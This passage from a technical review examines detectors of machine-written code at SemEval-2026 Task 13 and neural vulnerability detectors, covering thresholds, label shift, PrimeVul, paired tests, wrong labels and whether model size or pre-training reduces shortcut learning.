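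Macro-F1 (0.243) is the only score Khamitov gives for ModernBERT, but it implies that the detector flagged at least 59% of the human-written programs as machine-written, whatever its recall for machine-written code. If it caught at least half of the machine-written programs, it must have flagged at least 83% of the human-written ones.

CodeBERT and ModernBERT both made most of their errors by labelling human-written programs "machine", even though most of the test sample is human-written. This does not fit Khamitov's claim that the classifiers over-predict the majority class without an adjusted threshold. The other benchmarks show the same pattern, with most errors made on human-written code from new domains.

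### What a higher threshold can recover

A detector's yes-or-no answers depend on the threshold as well as on how well its scores rank the programs. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Moving the threshold does not change the order, so if a higher threshold lifts macro-F1 well above 0.5, the scores must still partly separate the two classes.

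Three teams reported such gains. Khamitov trained a support vector machine on features of each program's abstract syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and raised the threshold on the output from 0.5 to 2.15. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned several language models and flagged a program as machine-generated only when a model gave that label a probability of 1.0. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026), in *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, recalibrated the scores of two CodeBERT models by percentile, without further training.

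| Detector | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on syntax-tree features (Khamitov) | 0.314 | 0.549 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Skurla and colleagues) | 0.480 | 0.698 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B (Skurla and colleagues) | 0.542 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (Skurla and colleagues) | 0.545 | 0.638 |
| CodeGemma-7B (Skurla and colleagues) | 0.596 | 0.644 |
| CodeLlama-70B (Skurla and colleagues) | 0.548 | 0.564 |
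| Two CodeBERT models (Thenmozhi D. and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Gemma's result is the clearest evidence that a detector can rank samples well and still score badly at a particular threshold. Skurla and colleagues tested eight models at the default threshold of 0.5, where Gemma was the worst, and five at 1.0, where it was the best. A developer who compared the models only at the default would have discarded it.

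The gain for the syntax-tree features is just as large, but most of it doesn't require ranking programs correctly, because flagging them at random at the right rate already gives a macro-F1 of 0.5. If the detector flagged 223 programs at its new threshold, a macro-F1 of 0.549 would mean that about 67 of them were machine-written, compared with 50 for random flags. That difference is about three standard errors, before allowing for the search over thresholds.

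The same reasoning applies in reverse to the six constant detectors in *AICD Bench*. The paper concludes that syntax-tree features are not a robust representation, but a detector that flags every program at the default threshold may still rank programs usefully, and its macro-F1 can't show whether it does.

A large gain does not rule out a shortcut either. In the earlier example of a word-count detector, comments and names such as "result" raised the score of a human-written production file. If they raise the scores of human-written and machine-generated production code by a similar amount, the ranking within that domain stays about the same, and a higher threshold corrects many of the labels. The detector still relies on the same surface cues, and it would need another threshold for a domain where comments are rarer.

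### Who chose the threshold, and on what data

Khamitov searched for a threshold that improved the syntax-tree model's out-of-distribution score, using the labels of the same programs the model was then scored on. On the official test set, the model scored only 0.467, lower than flagging programs at random at the right rate would score. The standard error of macro-F1 on 1,000 programs is roughly 0.016 here, so a lucky threshold probably can't explain the whole drop of 0.082. The official test set may also contain a different mix of programs.

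The threshold search also confounds Khamitov's ranking of methods. The thesis describes adjusted thresholds for all seven methods ranked above the direct classifiers, which apparently kept the default. At default thresholds, the best syntax-tree support vector machine scored 0.314, below CodeBERT's 0.403 and close to the word-count model's 0.300. The claim that structural features generalise better than direct classifiers therefore depends on comparing a model with a tuned threshold to models with default ones.

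The evidence is stronger for Khamitov's best method, which classifies only the comments in a program. It scored 0.671 on the sample and 0.638 on the official test set, and a well-placed threshold alone cannot explain scores that far above 0.5.

Skurla and colleagues based their threshold of 1.0 on earlier experience with detectors of machine-written prose rather than tuning it on the test labels. They did use the labelled test sample, along with validation data, to choose which version of each model to keep, as the organisers allowed. Their scores therefore show what a developer can achieve with a small labelled sample from the new source, and may overstate what is possible without one.

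Validation data from the old source are a poor substitute for data from the new source when choosing thresholds. Yotkova and colleagues divided programs into three groups by length and chose a separate threshold for each group using the validation set. Validation scores improved greatly, but the thresholds did not carry over consistently to the test set.

Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried to imitate the shift using only the training data. They held out each of the three languages in turn, trained on the other two, and chose the threshold that gave the highest macro-F1 on the combined held-out predictions. They chose a second threshold using 1,000 training programs that a simple logistic regression had misclassified, and averaged the two thresholds. They also set separate thresholds for individual languages. Their CodeBERT scored 0.737 on the official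 test set, while their baseline, a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights of two- to five-character sequences, scored 0.266.

CodeBERT can therefore do much better on the task than either of the detectors with uninformative flags. How much the thresholds contributed is unclear, because Ispas and Nisioi also balanced the languages, varied the training code and split long programs, and they did not test these changes separately. Their calibration programs were also all contest solutions, so the procedure simulated a shift to a new language but not to a new domain.

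Ispas and Nisioi report CodeBERT error rates of 14% for C++ and Java, 19% for C and 20% for JavaScript on a labelled subset of the test data. These rates are hard to interpret without the class mix in each language. With a mix like the one in Khamitov's sample, a detector that labelled all code as human-written would have an error rate of 22.3%.

### Correcting for label shift

There are standard methods for adapting a classifier when only the class shares have changed. If its outputs are accurate probabilities under the old shares p(y), Bayes' rule gives the probabilities under the new shares q(y):

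q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

For Khamitov's data, this correction multiplies the odds of "machine" by (0.223/0.523) / (0.777/0.477) = 0.26. An old output of 0.79 becomes a new probability of 0.5, so the threshold should move from 0.5 to 0.79. A detector with 98.8% recall on both classes would have few outputs between those two values, so the correction would hardly change its score. Gemma did much better at a threshold of 1.0, which suggests that this threshold was compensating for more than the change in class shares.

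In practice the new shares are usually unknown. Lipton and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's answers on unlabelled new data, a method for which they name work by Saerens and colleagues from 2002 as one antecedent. With two classes, let a be the share of machine-written programs that the detector flags on held-out data from the old source, b the share of human-written programs that it flags there, and m the share of all new programs that it flags. Under label shift a and b stay the same, so m = a·π + b·(1 − π), and the estimate of the new machine-written share is

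π = (m − b) / (a − b)

The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as a and b differ. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, weighting each example by q(y)/p(y) for its class.

With a = 0.988 and b = 0.012, the estimated share of machine-written programs for Khamitov's CodeBERT would be π = (0.655 − 0.012)/0.976 = 66%, three times the true share. For the detector of Subhiksha G and colleagues, which flagged 88.7% of the programs, the estimate would be about 89%. By Bayes' rule, an estimate of 66% would lower CodeBERT's threshold from 0.5 to 0.36, so the corrected detector would flag even more human-written programs.

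The estimate fails because the method assumes that p(x|y) stays the same, meaning that human-written programs in the new data look like those in the old data. Production code breaks this assumption, and the share of human-written programs that CodeBERT flagged rose from about 1% to 66%. A developer would need at least some labelled programs from the new source to detect the problem, because any flagged share between 1.2% and 98.8% in the unlabelled data is compatible with pure label shift for some π.

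### Telling the causes apart

Recall for each class and the AUC within each domain would separate most of these explanations:

| What has changed | Recall within each class | AUC within a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the class shares | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The general level of the scores in a new domain | Rises for one class, falls for the other | Roughly unchanged |
| The relation between the scores and authorship | Falls for at least one class at most thresholds | Falls |

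AUC has to be computed separately for each domain. Suppose a detector gives human-written contest solutions a score of 1 and machine-written ones a 3, and gives human-written production files a 4 and machine-written ones a 6. The AUC is 1 within each domain. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the overall AUC is only 0.75, because the human-written production files score higher than the machine-written contest solutions. No single threshold labels everything correctly, but thresholds of 2 for contest code and 5 for production code do.

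Few papers on Task 13 publish these measurements. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports an AUC of 0.999 on validation data and 0.851 on test data. This drop would mean that the ranking itself got worse and that no single threshold could restore the old score. However, the AUC pools all domains, and the published test figures are inconsistent. The two recalls imply an accuracy of about 0.85 on an even mix of classes, but the paper reports 0.892.

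Even a complete set of recalls and AUCs would not be enough to identify which property of the code moved the scores, so the single-cue edits described earlier are also needed. The change in score is more informative than the change in label, because an edit can remove much of a cue's influence without changing the label. If deleting the comments lowers the scores of human-written and machine-written production files equally, comments contribute to the wrong threshold but not to the poor ranking within the domain. If it mainly lowers the scores of the human-written files, comments were also distorting the ranking.

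## Classifiers that look for security flaws in code

A security flaw may be a single missing condition, whereas machine-written programs can differ from human-written ones in many places. Researchers have nevertheless trained the same kinds of classifier to find security flaws. They usually give the classifier a single function and ask whether it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues and found that 88% defined the task this way.

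### Labels from patches

Checking code for flaws takes experts a long time, so most large datasets get their labels from security patches. Dataset builders collect commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed a known vulnerability. They label the old version of each function a commit changed "vulnerable", and label the new version and the unchanged functions "benign".

Suppose a commit repairs this invented C function, which returns item number i from a list:

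```
int get(int *items, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0) return -1;
    return items[i];
}
```

The repaired version is:

```
int get(int *items, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;
    return items[i];
}
```

C does not check array limits automatically, so the first version reads memory beyond the end of the list when i is too large. The repair adds one more "i" and one more "count" but no new words. A classifier that records only which words occur in a function therefore gives both versions the same answer. A linear classifier that counts words could separate them only if the first version's score were so close to the threshold that the two repeated words moved it to the other side.

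### Published detectors on real projects

Researchers had reported accuracies of up to 95% for neural vulnerability detectors. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) retested four such detectors in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*. They also built a new dataset, ReVeal, from security patches to the Chromium and Debian projects; 9.16% of its functions are vulnerable. The table shows F1 scores (%) on the vulnerable class for three of the detectors.

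| Detector | Original paper | ReVeal, without retraining | ReVeal, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.40 | 12.18 | 15.70 |
| SySeVR | 85.20 | 10.37 | 30.25 |
| Devign | 73.26 | 16.68 | 29.87 |

Across all four detectors and two real-world datasets, F1 fell by an average of about 73% without retraining and 54% with it. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 16.8% on ReVeal, and none of the three detectors beat that without retraining.

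Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the drop partly to class imbalance, duplicates and irrelevant features. The class mix in the ReVeal test data accounts for an estimated 15 of the 73 F1 points that VulDeePecker lost. VulDeePecker's published precision and F1 imply that it caught 84% of the vulnerable samples and flagged about 6% of the others, in data where 31% were vulnerable. With the same rates on ReVeal, its F1 would be about 70%. Imbalance can also do harm during training, because a model trained on mostly benign functions tends to predict "benign".

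Many of the duplicates came from preprocessing. VulDeePecker cuts programs down to the statements related to a risky operation and replaces most names with generic ones such as "VAR1", which can make different code samples identical. Duplicates made up 67% of VulDeePecker's original data. The same preprocessing raised the share of duplicates in the ReVeal data from 0.6% to about 26%.

The team looked for irrelevant features using a tool that estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. In one function, a detector correctly predicted a flaw but gave the most weight to two lines near the top, although the flaw was in later calls that write text to a buffer. Such examples show that a detector can make a correct prediction based on irrelevant code, but they do not show how often this happens.

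*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) tested four detectors, including one that Chakraborty and colleagues had built to avoid these problems. All four produced many false positives on realistic data, even after training on similar data.

### PrimeVul

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tried to remove the faults in the data. They merged four older datasets and deleted duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function "vulnerable" only if it was the sole function changed by a security commit, or if the public vulnerability database named the function or its file. The resulting dataset, PrimeVul, contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. It uses the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing, and keeps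 functions from the same commit in the same split.

StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code, had an F1 score of 68.26% when fine-tuned and tested on BigVul, an older dataset. The same model's F1 score on PrimeVul was 3.09%, lower than the 5.2% a detector would get by flagging every function. Its accuracy on PrimeVul was still 97.09% because almost all the test functions are benign.

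After fine-tuning on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 reached an F1 of 18.05%. The gap between 3% and 18% reflects the change of dataset between training and testing. For the 18% and 68% scores, the training and test data came from the same collection, so the gap between them suggests that BigVul made the task look much easier than it is. The class mix explains only part of that gap. Risse and colleagues report that 4.5% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in the PrimeVul test set, and that difference alone would lower an F1 of 68% to roughly 57%.

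Ding and colleagues also tested the retrained StarCoder2 with its threshold set to flag at most 0.5% of benign functions. It missed 89.6% of the vulnerabilities, so a poorly chosen threshold does not explain the result either.

### Testing a function against its own repair

PrimeVul also contains pairs like the two versions of get(), in which the vulnerable and repaired functions share at least 80% of their text. A detector can label both functions correctly, label both vulnerable, label both safe, or reverse the labels. The table gives the percentage of the 564 test pairs with each outcome. The last column, calculated from the others, is the accuracy over individual functions.

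| Detector | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 2.30 | 8.16 | 88.30 | 1.24 | 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 52.3 |
| Random guessing | 22.70 | 26.24 | 26.42 | 24.65 | 49.0 |

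StarCoder2 gave both versions the same answer in 96% of pairs, as a detector keyed to vocabulary would. Ding and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, since guessing got more pairs entirely right. But guessing also reversed far more pairs. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a fairer comparison:

both correct − reversed = recall − false-positive rate

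This difference is zero on average for any detector whose flags are unrelated to the flaw. For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, it is 4.6 points, with 73 correct pairs and 47 reversed ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 can probably distinguish flawed code from repaired code slightly better than chance, but not nearly well enough to be useful.

### Edits that keep the meaning

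In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) ran invariance tests on six fine-tuned detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. They edited functions from Devign, a dataset drawn from two open-source projects, in ways that should not affect the label. The eleven edits included renaming parameters, changing their order, inserting comments and adding code that never runs. The table shows the average accuracy.

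| Training functions | Test functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.7% |
| Original | Edited | 63.2% |
| Edited in the same way | Edited | 65.0% |
| Edited in a different way | Edited | 62.5% |

Training the detectors on the same edit recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training them on a different edit (last row) left them slightly less accurate than training on no edited data. This suggests that they had not learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

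Some edits lowered scores much more than the averages suggest. Defining an extra function and calling it lowered scores by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector, and pasting code from the training set into a comment lowered them by 2.1 to 11.5. Renaming the function or its parameters reduced them by about one point or less. The detectors may still rely on vocabulary, because the names of local variables and called functions stayed the same.

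Risse and Böhme also built a paired dataset, VulnPatchPairs, by adding the repaired version of each vulnerable function in Devign. Detectors trained on the ordinary Devign data averaged 43.4% accuracy on these pairs. A detector that always gave both versions the same answer would score 50%, so these detectors must have labelled more pairs backwards than correctly, possibly because they associated safety checks with functions that had a history of security patches, and a repair often adds another check. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published accuracies do not match those implied by the published recall and false-positive rates. Training on pairs instead raised accuracy on pairs to 59.8%.

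### Functions that cannot be judged alone

Whether the first version of get() is exploitable depends on the rest of the program. If every caller checks that i is smaller than count, the missing check does no harm. Risse and colleagues examined how common such cases are. Two security researchers studied 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" in BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, along with their patches. They confirmed a vulnerability in 151, and recognising it always required information from outside the function, most often the behaviour of another function or the possible values of an argument. For 82 of 90 functions labelled "secure", the team could also invent a plausible context that would make the function vulnerable.

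If the functions alone do not show whether they are vulnerable, high scores need another explanation. The team trained a gradient boosting classifier, the same type of model as CatBoost, on word counts alone as a kind of partial-input baseline. The table compares its F1 with the best published score and with the F1 that a detector would get by flagging everything, calculated from the share of each class.

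| Dataset | Share vulnerable | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking, but the Devign F1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because flagging every function gives a higher F1 than the word-count model. Accuracy is more informative on Devign, where the word-count model reached 63% and the best published detector 68%, while always answering "benign" would give 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts gave almost no useful information, so the best detector must have used something else.

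Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the leading detectors rely on such cues. A prediction from a single function can also be legitimate even when the vulnerability depends on context, because a missing check makes a vulnerability more likely, though nobody can be certain without seeing the callers. If 30% of functions like the first get() had an unsafe caller, the best answer would be "benign", and it would be right 70% of the time. Undecidable functions therefore limit how well a detector can do by legitimate means, which makes a nearly perfect score suspicious.

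### Separating the causes

These studies describe several faults that can occur together, and each needs its own test:

| Cause | Effect on the score | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in both training and test data | The detector can answer from memory | Remove the copies and rescore the same detector |
| Wrong labels | The detector can score by recognising functions that patches touched | Have experts recheck the patches |
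| Undecidable functions | Limit what a detector can achieve by legitimate means | Have experts judge with and without the context |
| Shortcuts | The detector succeeds through cues unrelated to the flaw | Edit the cue and keep the flaw |

Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul had an exact copy in its training data. Memorising those copies could raise recall by at most 12.7 points, too little to explain an F1 of 68%. But the random split also divided functions from the same commit between the training and test sets. These functions often have the same flaw and fix, and a count of exact copies misses them. Comparing BigVul with PrimeVul cannot isolate any one cause, because PrimeVul changed the duplicates, labels, split and class mix together.

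Wrong labels are common, but researchers disagree about how common. In samples of 50 to 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" in Devign, Ding and colleagues judged 24% of the labels correct, Risse and colleagues 47%, and Risse and Böhme 68%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance at those sample sizes. The teams used different criteria, and Ding and colleagues did not count a function if the flaw was spread across several functions.

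Some of these errors are systematic. When a fix adds a parameter to a function, every caller has to change too, and the dataset labels all the callers "vulnerable". A detector that has seen some of these callers in training can recognise the others by the name of the function they call, so its predictions match the labels without identifying a flaw.

Wrong labels also lower the score that a perfect detector can get on pairs. If a share q of the "vulnerable" versions really are vulnerable, and all the repaired ones are safe, a perfect detector has an accuracy of (1 + q)/2. Ding and colleagues estimate q at 36% for VulnPatchPairs, which would give a perfect detector 68%. Detectors trained on pairs reached 59.8%, which would be only about 8 points lower.

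A classifier can fail a pair test because of a shortcut, a wrong label or missing context. Meaning-preserving edits give cleaner evidence of shortcuts because they leave the function's label and context unchanged, even if the label is wrong. Accuracy could also drop because an edit breaks the match with a memorised copy, but Ding and colleagues found copies of only 0.6% of the vulnerable test functions in Devign.

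### Newer language models and wider context

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their results do not show what current models can do. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs and other paired benchmarks. It compared the share of pairs in which each model labelled both members correctly. On each of six benchmarks, the best of seven models scored between 7 and 18 percentage points higher than the worst. Using a language model instead of a fixed rule to read the verdicts could change a model's score by a similar amount. The median change was close to zero, but individual changes ranged from −11 to +17 points.

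The flag rate in the paper's title affects the score even when a detector is guessing. A detector that flags a share f of functions at random classifies both the flawed and the fixed version correctly in f · (1 − f) of the pairs. That is 25% when it flags half of the functions and 9% when it flags a tenth. A prompt that makes a model more cautious can therefore change its score as much as switching models would, without changing its ability to recognise flaws.

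Splitting the data by date also protects less against leakage when the detector is a large language model. PrimeVul's split keeps later patches out of the fine-tuning data, but the public code used for pre-training may already include both the flawed function and its repair.

A system that can read the whole repository should have an advantage, because it can check whether any caller of get() passes an index that is too large. Ding and colleagues and Risse and colleagues both recommend giving detectors more context, but the paired benchmarks do not yet establish how much the extra context helps. *Reva* (2026) compares agentic detectors, in which a language model works through a task in several steps, with a method that probes the same model, using 435 test pairs from PrimeVul. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of repository context because the whole method changes.

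Risse and colleagues warn that adding the repository may not be enough to fix the benchmarks, since detectors that ignore it already score well. A stricter test would keep the function fixed and edit its callers so the correct label changes, as Kaushik and colleagues did when they rewrote premises while leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Risse and colleagues also suggest asking for a test case that triggers the flaw in the real program. Running it would confirm the vulnerability without relying on a label taken from a patch.

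## Whether larger models, more pre-training or longer context fix the failure

The three general remedies for shortcut learning are a larger model, more pre-training and a longer context. Khamitov concludes that direct classifiers fail "regardless of model architecture, parameter count, or context window size". The number of parameters limits how complicated a function the network can fit, pre-training determines which features it starts with, and the context window determines how much of each input it receives. These remedies are easy to confuse because the largest models have usually also been pre-trained on the most text and accept the longest inputs.

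### Capacity and memorised exceptions

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the number of parameters and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA photographs, where the cue is gender because few of the blond people are men. The other was to tell waterbirds from land birds, where the cue is the background.

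The researchers trained with a reweighted loss, which multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is the share of the training set in that example's group. Blond men then count as much in total as any other group. They trained image networks of different widths for the hair task, and a logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed pre-trained network for the bird task.

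| Task and model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Hair, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Hair, overparameterised networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Birds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds, overparameterised models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, in contrast, fell as the models grew, so a developer who compared only averages would have chosen a large model that misclassified most of the blond men.

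Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. An overparameterised model can fit any example by memorising its random peculiarities, and training tends to favour the solution that requires the least memorisation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the cue is right for 95% of 10,000 training programs and the core feature is right for 85%. A model that follows the cue has to memorise 500 exceptions, while one that follows the core feature has to memorise 1,500, so training tends to favour the cue. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and the reweighted loss penalises errors on them heavily, so the model has to rely more on the core feature.

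They prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one cue and N noise inputs that it can use to memorise. With n training examples, of which n_min contradict the cue, the squared size of the weights satisfies

- ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_min for some model that uses the cue and ignores the core feature
- ‖w‖² ≥ c · n for every model that uses the core feature and ignores the cue

where a, b and c do not depend on the number of examples. Training favours small weights, so it favours the cue when n_min is much smaller than n. The argument resembles Nagarajan and colleagues' account of geometric skew. If the cue is right at least 2,000 times as often as it is wrong and is much less noisy than the core feature, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 once N is large enough. With no noise inputs, it can stay below 1/4. Reweighting doesn't help the large model, because once a linear model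 can fit all the training data, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin classifier.

Capacity is not harmful in itself, though. In simulations, the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, and larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones when all groups were the same size. Larger models also did better on photographs when the researchers discarded images until the groups were equal. In the example with 10,000 programs, balancing the groups this way would leave the 500 exceptions and 500 others. A model that followed the cue would then have to memorise 500 programs, while one that followed the core feature would have to memorise only about 150. On the hair task, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network.

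Two differences limit how far these results apply to code detectors. Most direct classifiers minimise the ordinary average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size with that loss. Detectors for Task 13 also show little sign of memorisation. The three language models that Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tuned had the same F1 on training and validation data to three decimals, whereas a model that had memorised many exceptions should score higher on its training data.

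The exceptions that matter most in Task 13, human-written production files, are also missing from the training set, which contains only contest solutions. A network therefore has none to memorise or reweight, and can learn what they look like only from pre-training.

### What pre-training adds

Pre-training helped in several experiments on text. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that it made text classifiers more robust to distribution shift, and Tu and colleagues traced the gain to the minority of examples that contradict the cue. Warstadt and colleagues similarly found that models pre-trained on more words needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the linguistic rule. The results on the revised film reviews are also consistent with this, since BERT lost about five points and the word-count models lost far more.

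If pre-training works by helping models make better use of counterexamples, it should help less with production code, because Task 13's training set contains no examples of it.

Ispas and Nisioi compared four pre-trained networks with nearly the same fine-tuning procedure.

| Pre-trained network | Parameters | Macro-F1 on the official test set |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 0.737 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 0.730 |
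| CodeT5+ | 220 million | 0.727 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 0.669 |

All four scored far above the same team's word-count baseline. The three 125-million-parameter encoders share an architecture, so Ispas and Nisioi attribute the differences between them to pre-training, which for UniXcoder also included generating code. CodeT5+, the largest of the four, misclassified 38% of JavaScript programs in a labelled subset, compared with 20% for CodeBERT.

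Results from other teams suggest that the choice among these networks matters less than how a team uses them. UniXcoder did worst here, yet *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports 0.845 with it, although that paper's test figures don't fully agree with one another. GraphCodeBERT's results varied even more. Yotkova and colleagues used its output vectors as features for standard classifiers, and the best of these scored 0.982 on validation data and 0.251 on the labelled test sample. In the same experiment, CodeT5+ fell from 0.975 to 0.494, and CodeRankLLM, a network built for code search, fell from 0.953 to 0.337. Good pre-trained features are therefore not enough if the classifier on top of them is trained only on contest solutions.

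### Model size in two Task 13 systems

Two teams fine-tuned language models of very different sizes for Task 13 and got different results. Berdichevsky and colleagues trained three Qwen models with the same recipe. The "prompted" column gives each model's score without fine-tuning, when the team only asked it whether the code was machine-generated.

| Model | Prompted, test | Fine-tuned, validation | Fine-tuned, test |
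|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.436 | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.508 | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.449 | 0.996 | 0.789 |

The three models, with 8, 32 and 72 billion parameters, score within 0.005 of each other on validation data but are 0.339 apart on the test set. Most of that gap is between the 8 and 32 billion models, and going from 32 to 72 billion adds only 0.029. The team later gained about as much by choosing a better checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) for the 32 billion model, which raised its score from 0.730 in the competition to 0.760.

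Berdichevsky and colleagues describe robustness as improving steadily with scale. But three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and the largest comes from an older generation with different pre-training. The improvement from 8 to 32 billion parameters is stronger evidence, since both models belong to the same generation and the test set has 500,000 programs, but it depends on one published fine-tuning run of the smaller model.

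It is also unclear why the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.450. A detector that labelled everything "human" would score 0.437, if the official test set has the same class mix as the labelled sample. The team chose the more probable label, a threshold of 0.5, so the model may still rank programs fairly well, as Gemma did. The larger Qwen models may rank programs better, or they may only have more suitable thresholds.

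Skurla and colleagues found no such trend. At the default threshold, their four Qwen2.5-Coder models, which belong to one family and had the same fine-tuning recipe, scored as follows on the official test set:

| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.495 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.517 |

Among the first four models, the score rises and then falls as size increases, and the largest scores barely higher than the smallest. Across all eight models, four of which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and score is −0.07. CodeLlama, the largest of the eight, has the lowest score of the five models that the team tested at a higher threshold.

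Small networks can also do well. Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT scored higher than any of Skurla and colleagues' models did at either threshold, including CodeLlama, which has 560 times as many parameters.

None of this evidence comes from Khamitov's own experiments, which cannot support a claim about the effect of parameter count. Limited GPU memory kept the fine-tuned networks between 110 and 149 million parameters. The largest was only about 1.4 times the size of the smallest, compared with 140 times in Skurla and colleagues' study.

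### How the two recipes differ

The two teams used none of the same models, so their recipes are hard to compare directly. The main differences are these:

| | Berdichevsky and colleagues | Skurla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | The model completes a prompt with "0" or "1" | A new output layer, without a prompt |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Passes over the training data | At most 1 | Up to 3 |
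| Examples per update | 64 | 1 |
| Balancing | Equal numbers for each combination of language and label | Limits for each language and generator, then equal classes |
| Data for choosing the checkpoint | Validation data from the training source | Validation data and the labelled test sample |
| Base models | General-purpose | Mostly specialised in code |

These choices led to very different amounts of training. Berdichevsky and colleagues drew 9,225 programs from each of the six combinations of language and label, because the smallest combination had only that many. This gives about 55,000 programs in total and roughly 865 updates. Skurla and colleagues used up to 40,000 programs and updated the model after each one, so three passes would take up to 120,000 updates, at four times the learning rate. Both teams trained only a small set of added weights, but Skurla and colleagues' models probably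 moved much further from their pre-trained state.

That could explain why size helped in one case but not the other. If a detector performs well on production code because of what it learned in pre-training, a larger model has an advantage only if fine-tuning preserves that knowledge. Berdichevsky and colleagues propose this explanation. They report that higher learning rates and more passes over the data raised in-distribution scores and lowered test scores, but they present this as an observation, not a controlled comparison.

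The explanation does not fit the smaller models well. The gentler recipe did much better with 32 billion parameters (0.760 against 0.517), but the longer training did better with 7 or 8 billion (0.578 against 0.450). Skurla and colleagues used labelled test programs to choose checkpoints, which may have helped them at the smaller size but cannot explain why they fell behind at the larger one. The prompt format may also contribute to the difference. If a large model can already interpret the question, training needs to adjust its answer only slightly, whereas a new output layer has to be trained for the task on contest solutions. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of output on the same model with everything else equal.

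### How much of the program the detector reads

Khamitov treats ModernBERT's failure as evidence that a longer context window doesn't help. ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens, but Khamitov fine-tuned it on inputs of at most 1,024, only twice the 512 that CodeBERT can read. The comparison also changes the base model and its pre-training. It shows that a somewhat wider window doesn't prevent the collapse, but not that context length has no effect.

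The length of the test programs is a simpler reason to doubt that truncation caused the collapse. Ispas and Nisioi report that they average 1,421 characters, or about 350 to 480 tokens at three to four characters per token, so most of them probably fit into a 512-token window. Khamitov's CodeBERT flagged about two-thirds of the human-written programs, and many of those must have been short enough to avoid truncation.

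Longer inputs did seem to help in another of Khamitov's systems. It cuts each program into overlapping chunks of 400 tokens, each starting 200 tokens after the last, up to eight chunks or 1,800 tokens. A fine-tuned UniXcoder turns every chunk into a vector of 768 numbers, and the system keeps the largest value in each position. It then adds features from the syntax tree and from CodeT5+, and a support vector machine with a tuned threshold makes the decision. These are the scores on the labelled test sample:

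| Input to the support vector machine | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, up to 512 tokens | 0.516 |
| CodeT5+, up to 512 tokens | 0.555 |
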